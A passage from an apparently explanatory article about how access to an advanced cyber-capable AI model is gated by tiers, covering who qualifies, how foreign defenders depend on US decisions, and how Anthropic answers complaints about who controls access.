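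Her approval would still cover only her own research, not client work, so she would need a second one for her hospital contract. If she wanted to simulate an attack on the hospital, she would have to apply as an organisation. A small firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for that tier if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. These conditions make it harder to qualify with a fake firm, but they also exclude an honest consultant who works alone.

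Defenders outside the United States also have to worry that the US government will cut off their access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that events in June showed the US government could withdraw it within days, even from allies. They note that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models, so most countries can't easily build their own. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. One drawback of restricted access that defenders can't rely on is that it gives them a reason to keep open-weight models available, which attackers could use too.

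Anthropic's main reply is that the narrow access was temporary. It said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It has since opened the lower tiers, made Mythos 5 available through products that return only results, and offered free scans to open-source projects. This is a fairly good answer to the complaint that too few defenders had access.

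The complaint about who decides remains unanswered, because for now Anthropic decides who gets access, together with the US government in the top tier. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges the second application too.
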